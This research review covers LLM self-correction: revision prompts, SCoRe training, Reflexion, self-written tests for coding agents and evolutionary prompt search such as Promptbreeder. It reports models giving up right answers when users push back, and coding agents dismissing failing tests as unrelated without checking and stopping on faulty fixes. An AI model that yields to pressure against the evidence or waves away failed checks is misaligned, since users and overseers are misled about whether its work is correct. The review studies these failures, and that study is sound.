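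The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell 6 points because most of its first answers were right. A user's challenge differs from a model's own review because training may have taught the model to defer to people. But an agent's loop often sends the model a message much like a user's challenge, and the request to check may prompt the model to respond as if something is wrong.

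### Training a model to revise

All of these results come from models that had not been trained specifically to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued that models have to be taught this skill, and that the obvious ways of teaching it fail. When they trained a model to imitate its own successful revisions, it still changed right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged stopped this, but the model then fixed hardly any wrong answers. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers also taught the model to correct the mistakes it had made before training, not the ones it made afterwards.

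Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts didn't work either. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone, which earns just as much reward on the training problems as learning to revise. Their method, SCoRe, blocks this shortcut in two stages. In the first stage, training rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

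> bonus = *α* × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

The scores are 0 or 1, and *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and leaving the score unchanged adds nothing.

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, revision originally lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 52.6% to 41.4%. After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement came from the drop in the share of right answers that revision made wrong, from about 30% to 2%. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Without the first stage of training, the gain from revision was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6.

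Kumar and colleagues describe a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which combines the 4.4 points the model gained by revising after training with the 11.2 points it lost by revising before training. The instruction probably contributed to that loss by telling the model that there might be an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the untrained model lost only 1 point. The gain from revising was larger in programming, where a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval after one revision.

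Trained revision also did well when the number of solutions was held equal. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers, revising each once, and then taking the vote raised it by 10.5 points. The model revises without outside feedback, but its training used the correct answer to every problem. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision, so a second may be less useful.

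### Reasoning models and the 2023 finding

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learn to check themselves through less targeted training. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the final answer is correct. The reasoning often includes checks, doubts and changes of direction. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. Most examples in ordinary datasets contained none, while typical examples written by reasoning models contained between 30 and 170. Training an ordinary model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced its blind spot for its own errors by 76%.

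Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the checks that followed confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

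This method doesn't measure corrections that a model makes before its first answer, and those may matter more than later ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested open reasoning models by giving them a wrong first step. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, so they usually recovered from the error or ignored it. Kang and colleagues also found that training on solutions with more checking raised the accuracy of the first answer by 3.75 points, while later corrections added only 0.3 points. Examples of checking may teach a model more ways to solve problems, so that it has less to correct.

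The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. In the broadest recent test, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models revised their answers on several kinds of task, and revision raised average accuracy on all of them. The biggest gains were on satisfiability problems, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100%.

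Where the model had no such check, the gains were smaller and less reliable. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, only two of the five models improved by a statistically clear margin. Haiku gained 2.5 points despite abandoning more than three-quarters of its right answers. This was possible because only 11% of its first answers were right, but it looks more like guessing again than finding errors. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated sampling, so their results don't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation. The same uncertainty applies to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), whose system of repeated checking and revision reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

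Some newer models still give up right answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed up with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". The table gives the number of right answers for three of the models.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
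| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |

Gemini barely changed its answers, Claude gave in when flatly contradicted, and GPT-5.2 did worse after a mild question than after a contradiction. These models date from 2025 and have since had successors, but the problem persists. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, depending on its stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones.

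Long reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent a model from giving a wrong answer under pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that, under repeated pushback, reached the right conclusion in their reasoning but then gave a wrong answer.

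## Retrying a task with written reflections on past failures

A model revises much better when it gets external feedback that its answer is wrong. But an agent that has taken thirty actions still has to work out which ones to change. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the agent works this out by writing a short note after a failed attempt about what went wrong and what to do next time. It then restarts the task with the note in its context and its weights unchanged.

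### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the loop from four parts.

1. The actor is a language model that attempts the task, either by reasoning its way to an answer or by alternating reasoning with actions.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, usually as a pass or a fail. It can be a comparison with the known answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another language model.
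3. The self-reflection model is a language model that reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note.
4. The memory holds the latest notes, one for programming and up to three for other tasks. Older notes drop out so that the context doesn't overflow.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, next to a desk lamp, and picks up the mug. It then starts looking for a lamp and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and gets the reply "Nothing happens". It moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, decides it has found one, and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens either time, and the attempt fails.

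The agent writes in its note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis in this note is doubtful, because the agent took the mug first again on the second attempt and it made no difference. The note helped by recording where the lamp was, which is useful only because the room resets to the same state. In another room, the note could lead the agent to the wrong desk.

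### The 2023 results

The evaluator differed from test to test, so the scores don't all measure the same ability. The ALFWorld agent used GPT-3, and the other rows show results for GPT-4.

| Test | Evaluator inside the loop | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Hand-written rule | About 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, agent looks up the facts | Exact match with the known answer | 39% | 51% |
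| HotpotQA, agent receives the relevant text | Exact match with the known answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, basic Python problems | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, translated into Rust | Tests the model wrote | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

In ALFWorld, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The simulator signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so Shinn and colleagues made the agent stop and reflect if it had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. The comparison agent restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials. Many of its failures began when it acted as if it were holding an object that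 it had never picked up. The comparison agent was a fairer baseline than a single attempt, but a task counted as solved if any trial solved it, so neither agent's score could fall.

On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed. Huang and colleagues found that the gains from revision depended on this same help from the answer key. But one comparison suggests that the written reflections were also useful. Giving the agent the record of its last attempt helped somewhat, and adding a reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points.

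The programming results are closer to what an agent could achieve alone. The model wrote its own tests, discarded any that weren't valid code, and kept up to six. It submitted its program if the program passed those tests. The benchmark's official tests determined only the final score. But reflection may not have been the best use of the extra attempts, since *AI Agents That Matter* found that plain retries worked better and cost less.

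### Why the score fell on MBPP

GPT-4 initially scored about 80% on both sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Retrying with written reflections raised its score by 11 points on HumanEval but lowered it by 3 on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the model wrote to check its own programs. Among programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The agent stops retrying when its tests pass, so it submitted those wrong programs without trying to fix them.

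But stopping too early can't fully explain the result, because an agent that submits a wrong first attempt does no worse than one with no loop. To score below the baseline, the agent has to break correct programs, and it had many chances to do so. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues considered such false alarms the less harmful kind of error, because the agent can notice while reflecting that the test is wrong and leave its code alone. But noticing this depends on the model's judgement, which the tests were supposed to replace.

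They also tested the method with parts removed one at a time on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, whose compiler gives detailed error messages.

| Version | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no loop | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 34 of 50 | 68% |

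Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was right, so it kept editing and made some programs worse, as usually happens with intrinsic self-correction. Without the written explanation, the tests and the compiler still caught mistakes, but the agent's fixes didn't address them. The agent seems to use the tests to decide when to change something, and the reflection to help decide what to change. The evidence for this is thin, because the versions' scores differ in steps of only four problems, and a single score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

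### Self-written tests in newer agents

Models write much better code than they did in 2023, but the tests they write are still weak evidence that their code is correct. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reported large gains on HumanEval and MBPP when models debugged with tests known to be correct, but debugging with their own tests worked poorly on the same problems.

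*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 requests in real software projects. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Hidden tests rejected 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those made after the agent's own tests passed. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents built software features in stages. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

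The agents' tests may still have helped, since these figures leave out any bugs that an agent found and fixed before submitting. The benchmarks also contain errors. When another model re-examined the failures in BOBA, it attributed about a sixth of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. But a passing test at the end is a poor guide to whether an agent should stop. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty fix. Continuing rarely helped, since only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

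False alarms are still common too. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone, then ran the tests on correct code by human developers. The correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. Agents may have learned to distrust such failures, but they seldom check. In *FeatureArc*, agents finished 367 stages with a failing test. In 321 of those stages, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their changes or older than them. They first ran the same test on the original code in only 23 of the 321.

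A small amount of outside feedback helps more. In BOBA, agents that received no message repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing hidden tests during the next request, depending on the model. A single message saying only that verification had failed raised this to between 28% and 60%.

### Notes compared with plain retries

Reflexion failed to improve performance in two of the original experiments. On WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its written reflections weren't useful. They thought the task needed more varied searching than the agent could manage. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, accuracy on HumanEval was 26% with and without reflection. The researchers concluded that only stronger models can explain their own errors well enough to correct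 them.

The WebShop failure turned out to depend on the model. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with an agent that starts again without notes, using WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. Both agents shared the same first attempt and had five more if it failed. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
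|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. The largest gain, 16 points, has a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points, while most of the other differences are small. Both agents got the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation, because Reflexion makes extra model calls to write its notes.

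A note can hurt performance by committing the agent to one explanation of its failure. In one WebShop case, the Reflexion agent kept its explanation of the first failure through five more attempts and never succeeded. The agent without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Bai and colleagues also returned to ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o mini, varying how often the agent saw its notes. In the 2023 experiments, HotpotQA agents without notes never solved a question they had first got wrong. With GPT-4o mini, retrying without notes solved 14 of 64 such questions, raising accuracy from 36% to 50%. Agents that always saw their notes were slightly ahead for three trials but finished at 49%.

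In ALFWorld, agents solved 74.6% of tasks when they retried without notes and 76.1% when they saw notes before every retry. Showing the notes before about three-quarters of the retries gave the highest score, 81.3%, although the final differences were within the margin of error. Agents that saw notes before every retry solved 15 tasks that agents without notes missed, but missed 13 that agents without notes solved.

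Notes help partly by making the agent less likely to repeat exactly what failed before. In the ALFWorld runs where agents saw notes only some of the time, they repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 11% of attempts with notes and 38% without. Repeating a failed sequence worked in none of 304 cases, but changing it worked in only 137 of 704, so the agent also needs a good idea of what to change. Bai and colleagues asked a model to list several possible strategies after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. This beat plain retries by 1.6 to 17 points in all six settings of their main experiment, though the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could have been due to chance.

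Written reflections help most when the feedback identifies the fault. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that solve optimisation problems by splitting them into parts, and a judge gives reasons when it rejects a method. Agents that reflected on those reasons succeeded on 66% of their retries, compared with 39% for agents that started afresh. When the judge had rejected the method, the next attempt passed that check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without it. GPT-6 Luna failed mostly because its solutions weren't good enough, and reflection made almost no difference to its results within three attempts. The reflecting agents also received their previous program, so the reflections may not explain all of the improvement. With ten attempts, agents solved nearly as many cases without reflection (963) as with it (970).

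If the feedback is only a pass or a fail, the agent has to find the cause itself, and a partly correct explanation may not help. *BenchTrace* (2026) found that reflections helped agents avoid repeating a failure when the reflections correctly identified the failure, the step where it happened and its cause. Agents that found the right step but gave the wrong reason tended to do worse than the others.

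Restarting the task also matters. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested a version in which a language model judged the agent after every action and the agent reflected without starting over. On 250 tasks with several devices, this version scored below the plain model for five of six models. The same agents without reflection scored within about a point of these results, so most of the loss came from working step by step. On 25 failure-recovery tasks, the results were mixed, with margins of error of 7 to 10 points.

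### Whether a note helps on another task

In all these experiments, the agent retries the same task. A note such as "the lamp is on desk 1" can help a great deal on that task but be useless on any other. Earlier attempts to train a model to write better notes, such as Retroformer (2023), also aimed to help the agent succeed on its next try at the same task. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, instead trained a model to write advice for tasks the agent had not yet seen.

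They used two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The actor carries out tasks and never changes. The reflector writes the actor's system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before every task. In each turn:

1. The actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks of one type, with one try at each.
2. The reflector reads the current prompt and the full record of the attempts, including whether each succeeded.
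3. It writes an analysis and a complete new prompt.
4. The actor uses the new prompt on a different batch of the same type.

To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues collected examples from 128 four-turn runs of this loop. For each example, the reflector proposed eight new prompts. The actor then used each prompt to retry the batch of tasks that the reflector had just read about, and its average success was the prompt's reward. Training with GRPO then made the better prompts more likely. Rewarding prompts on tasks the reflector had already seen could encourage advice specific to those tasks, so the researchers instructed it to write for future ones.

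In ALFWorld, the reflector was trained on four types of task, such as heating an object and putting it away, and tested on two new types. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, it was trained on four types and tested on four others. The figures below are success rates averaged over the best prompt from each of ten runs.

| New task type | Starting prompt | Untrained reflector, 3 tasks | Trained reflector, 3 tasks | Untrained reflector, 5 tasks | Trained reflector, 5 tasks |
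|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object and place it | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack: cross a dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack: put on an item | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap a wand | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

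The trained reflector did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 3.4 to 12.9 points. Many of these gaps are no larger than the spread between runs, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all. The untrained reflector also improved on the starting prompt in most cases, so the model already had some ability to draw general lessons.

In one of the new prompts, the trained reflector told the actor, after three failures to cool an object, to consider places like the fridge. This advice applies in any kitchen, unlike a Reflexion note about where a lamp is in one particular room.

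The reported gains over the starting prompt are probably too high, because Shalev and colleagues picked the best of each run's ten prompts using the same fixed set of tasks that gave its reported score. Hu and Tang analysed this selection bias. Both reflectors benefited from it, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the gains. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in use may not have a set of scored tasks for choosing a prompt.

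They also report that performance kept improving after the fourth turn, where the training examples ended. But they plot the best score so far, which cannot fall. Between 32.5% and 55% of the winning prompts came from the last six turns, less than the roughly 60% expected by chance if the prompts had not been getting better.

The skill of writing prompts carried over to another benchmark in only one of two cases. Shalev and colleagues took the reflectors trained on MiniHack and tested them on all six types of ALFWorld task. The one trained with five tasks per batch beat the untrained model on four types, including a rise from 21.9% to 40.6% on heating an object, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The one trained with three tasks per batch did worse than the untrained model on all six. Shalev and colleagues suspect it had too little to learn from, because if the actor fails every task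 under all eight proposed prompts, the rewards are all zero and don't distinguish between the prompts.

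## Evolving prompts by mutation and selection

The reflector that Shalev and colleagues trained wrote each new prompt after reading what had gone wrong. A cruder way to improve a prompt is to generate many versions, score each one on questions with known answers, and keep the best. Because this method selects prompts by score alone, the model that writes them doesn't have to work out why any of them succeeds.

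### Searching with a fixed instruction

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and proposes instructions that could have produced those outputs. APE collects about 50 proposals, tests them on training examples and returns the one that scores highest. On 24 simple language tasks, such as making words plural, its instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. The researchers also tried repeating the process by having the model write variants of the best instructions so far. Quality levelled off after about three rounds, and the top instruction usually stayed the same, so they left repetition out of the standard method.

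Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, made repeated rounds more effective by showing the model its past results. At each step, their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), gives the model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample questions, and collects eight new instructions. On GSM8K, five steps were enough to find "Let's do the math!", which raised accuracy from 60.8% to 76.3%. When the model instead wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting one. However, the scores inside the loop overstated how well the instructions worked on new questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions.

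*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and make new ones by combining or altering the better ones. In one version, the model merges two prompts and then alters the result. In another, the model finds where two prompts differ, alters only those parts and combines them with the best prompt so far. With GPT-3.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, the two versions beat "Let's think step by step" by averages of 2.5 and 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues found that both versions lowered accuracy on GSM8K when they started from generic prompts, and blamed the lack of sample questions, without which the model has little idea what the task is.

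In all three methods, people write the instruction for producing new prompts, and it stays the same throughout the search.

### How Promptbreeder works

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) lets that instruction evolve as well. Its population contains 50 units. Each unit has two task-prompts, which are instructions for doing the task, and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. The model uses the first task-prompt to write some working for a question, then uses the second to get an answer from that working. A unit's fitness is its accuracy on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set.

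To start a run, researchers supply a one-sentence description of the problem, a list of mutation-prompts, and a list of "thinking styles" such as "Let's think step by step". The program joins the description to a random entry from each list, and the model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. For GSM8K, this produced prompts as different as "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer".

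Two rules then produce new text:

> *P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*)
>
> *M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*)

*P* is a task-prompt, *M* is a mutation-prompt, and *H* is a hyper-mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts ("Please summarize and improve the following instruction:"). The plus sign joins two pieces of text, and LLM( ) is the model's output when given the joined text.

The first rule alone would improve the prompts but not the way of improving them. The second rule makes the system self-referential, because the improvement process then changes part of itself. A mutation-prompt that tends to produce good task-prompts should spread, since the program copies it along with the winning units. Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal rested on the same idea.

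The self-reference is limited, though. *H* never changes, and a mutation-prompt has no score of its own, so a poor one can survive for a long time if it shares a unit with a good task-prompt.

### One tournament

Selection works by pairing units off. In this example from a GSM8K run, the scores and the final prompt are invented.

1. The program picks two units at random. Unit A has the model draw a diagram of the problem. Unit B has it break the problem into smaller parts.
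2. The model answers 100 training questions with each unit. It gets 58 right with A and 66 right with B, so B wins.
3. The program copies B and picks a type of mutation at random. This time it picks one that rewrites the mutation-prompt.
4. The model reads *H* and the copy's mutation-prompt, which asks for an explanation suitable for a child. It writes a new mutation-prompt: "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child".
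5. The model applies the new mutation-prompt to the copy's task-prompt and writes "Split the problem into small steps and do them one at a time".
6. The mutated copy overwrites A. The original B stays as it was, and the population is still 50.

If the mutation was harmful, the copy will probably lose a later tournament, but not necessarily the next one. Suppose one unit has a true accuracy of 80% and its opponent 75%. If each answers its own random batch of 100 questions, the weaker unit will win about one time in five.

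### The five classes of mutation

| Class | What the model works from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A task-prompt and its mutation-prompt, or just the problem description | "A list of 100 hints:" follows the description, and the first hint becomes the new task-prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | A list of current task-prompts, or of the unit's most successful ancestors | "GENOTYPES FOUND IN ASCENDING ORDER OF QUALITY", followed by the ancestors |
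| Hyper-mutation | A mutation-prompt, or the problem description and a thinking style | "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" |
| Lamarckian | Working that led to a correct answer | "I gave a friend an instruction and some advice", then the working, then "The instruction was:" |
| Crossover and context shuffling | Nothing, because the program moves the text itself | No prompt; after a mutation there is a 10% chance that a task-prompt from another unit replaces the current one |

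The Lamarckian class is named after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In this class, the model takes a successful solution and writes an instruction that might have produced it. Context shuffling applies only when the units also carry worked examples for the model to imitate, and it changes which examples they carry.

Much of this machinery exists to keep the prompts varied. Fernando and colleagues thought that APE had levelled off partly because its candidates became too alike. When Promptbreeder lists the current task-prompts for the model to extend, it leaves out any that closely resemble another on the list. One type of mutation lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst, because when the order was labelled correctly, the model tended to write something too close to the last entry.

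### Scores and costs in 2023

Promptbreeder's runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations, with 25 tournaments in each. Using Google's PaLM 2-L and no worked examples, it reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's best prompt and 77.9% for APE's. On a hate-speech classification task it reached 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The winning pair of prompts was long and included a definition of hate speech and steps for applying it.

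These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was already above 90% on GSM8K in 2023 without any such search. The comparison between methods is also shaky. APE's prompt scored 77.9% in the Promptbreeder tests but 58.8% when Yang and colleagues tested the same wording on the same model. The two teams probably inserted the prompt or extracted the answer differently. If such details can change a score by 19 points, they could easily account for Promptbreeder's 3.7-point lead over OPRO.

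The number of model calls in a run follows from the set-up. Fernando and colleagues report 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations per experiment, each with 100 questions, and every question takes one call for the working and one for the answer:

> 1,000 × 100 × 2 = 200,000 calls
>
> 2,000 × 100 × 2 = 400,000 calls

Writing the mutations adds at most a few thousand calls. OPRO needs about as many calls in total if it runs for its full 200 steps, because scoring eight instructions per step on about 260 questions takes roughly 420,000 calls. Most of Promptbreeder's calls were very short, with at most 30 tokens (word fragments) of working and 5 of answer, whereas agents' tasks are much longer. At the price Kapoor and colleagues paid, a little under two dollars per rollout, 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts would cost between $180,000 and $370,000.

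### Whether evolving the mutation-prompts helped

Fernando and colleagues tested the self-referential parts by removing them one at a time, in smaller runs with 10 units and 200 evaluations. On the mathematics tests, removing any part usually lowered fitness. The varied set of starting task-prompts was the most valuable part. In one case, on GSM8K, the system did better when every unit started with the same mutation-prompt. These comparisons measure how often the reduced system scored higher than the full one, so they don't show how large the differences were.

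The researchers reported accuracies for the hate-speech task. They replaced its problem description with the uninformative "Solve the Problem", so the system had to work out what the task was.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.6% |
| Full system without Lamarckian mutation | 64.6% |
| Lamarckian mutation as the only self-referential part | 68.7% |
| The same, with evolving mutation-prompts | 70.4% |
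| The same, with varied starting mutation-prompts as well | 73.7% |

Evolving the mutation-prompts added 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Varied starting mutation-prompts added 3.3 points, and varied starting task-prompts added the remaining 7.9. Removing Lamarckian mutation, which draws on worked solutions that matched the answer key, caused the largest loss. Because the task description was useless, those solutions were the system's best evidence of what the task was.

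Other figures are weaker evidence for self-reference than they first appear. On GSM8K, a form of hyper-mutation had the highest rate of producing a child fitter than its parent, at 42%. But that form writes a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a random thinking style, without using the existing one, so it doesn't build on anything learned about mutating during the run. The form that revises an existing mutation-prompt succeeded 23% of the time. The most successful mutation-prompt of the run, at 24%, was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is almost word for word the *H* that the researchers had written themselves.

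Luck also affects these success rates. An exact copy of a parent, scored on a fresh batch of 100 questions, would beat the parent's score nearly half the time. The chance is somewhat lower if the parent has just won a tournament, because its score was probably lucky. So even a 42% success rate doesn't show that the mutations were improving the prompts. The best prompts' strong results on separate test questions are better evidence of improvement.

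### What stays fixed

Promptbreeder can develop new ways of mutating prompts but not new ways of evaluating them. Fernando and colleagues say that the system, unlike human thought, is not self-referential in this respect. This limit is also a protection, because known answers determine the winner of every tournament, so a unit can't survive by making the test easier. The drawback is that the method works only where someone has a supply of questions with answers.

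Promptbreeder also fixes the structure of prompting, so the model applies two task-prompts in the same order to every question and evolution changes only their wording. A person might plan a solution to one problem and guess the answer to another, but Promptbreeder can't evolve that kind of choice.

The researchers also found that the model couldn't use fitness values. When they listed prompts with their scores, it mostly copied prompts from the list, so they left the scores out. Yang and colleagues also used PaLM 2-L to write prompts, but their method, OPRO, found better instructions when the model was given the scores. The layout may explain the difference, because OPRO also supplies sample questions and explains what the scores mean. Later methods such as *DelvePO* (2025) also tell the model how earlier prompts performed.

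### Why "SOLUTION" won

The best prompt Promptbreeder found for GSM8K without worked examples was the single word "SOLUTION", followed by a stray quotation mark. The second task-prompt was blank. Other prompts from the same search gave several lines of sensible advice about showing working and using correct notation, but scored lower.

Google had not trained this version of PaLM 2-L to follow instructions, so the model continued whatever text it received. In textbooks and on websites, the word "solution" after a problem usually comes just before a worked answer. The prompt probably cued the model to write one, without giving any advice about how to reason.

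Several other winning prompts suggest the same thing. For a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second task-prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." For a test of everyday knowledge, the researchers wrongly described the questions as mathematics problems. The best evolved prompts repeated the mistake but still scored 85.4%. When the units included worked examples, the task-prompts often became nonsense, because the examples had more influence on the answers.

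Nobody would have written "SOLUTION" as their best attempt, which is a good argument for searching by score. But the result also means that people can't always learn from a prompt they can read. Small changes in wording had large effects on this model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% on GSM8K for "Let's think step by step" and 49.4% for "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step".

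A model tuned to follow instructions may depend less on having the right prompt. In the same experiments, PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% with no instruction and 80.2% with the best one. Text-bison, a related model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, went from 56.8% to 68.5%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often disappears on a different benchmark or with a different model.

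### Evidence from current models

Whether evolved mutation-prompts improve results with current models is largely untested. A fair test would run the same system with and without the second update rule, several times each, on the same number of scored questions. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) includes a baseline called PromptBreeder, but it picks at random from three fixed instructions, which ask for a clearer prompt, more explicit reasoning or fewer words. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) also uses hand-written mutation prompts, in the style of OPRO and EvoPrompt.

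The wording of a mutation instruction seems to matter. *BLADE* (2025) compared fixed instructions in a system that evolves optimisation programs. An instruction to simplify kept the programs short and may have produced better ones, while another instruction made them much more varied. These results are a reason to choose the instruction carefully, but they don't show that evolution would choose it better than a person would.

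The self-referential idea has continued mainly in systems that design algorithms. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) describes a system that keeps or rewrites its mutation instructions based on how well the resulting algorithms perform. The instructions therefore get direct feedback, which Promptbreeder's lacked. *EvoX* (2026) revises the whole search strategy, including which earlier solutions the model sees and what kind of change it should make.

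The evidence for selection is clearer. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) tested an optimiser that accepted every mutation to a game-playing agent's prompt. The prompt drifted away from its best version, probably because the optimiser had no signal showing which changes had helped. In most games, the strictness of selection made little difference, although very strict selection could stop progress altogether.

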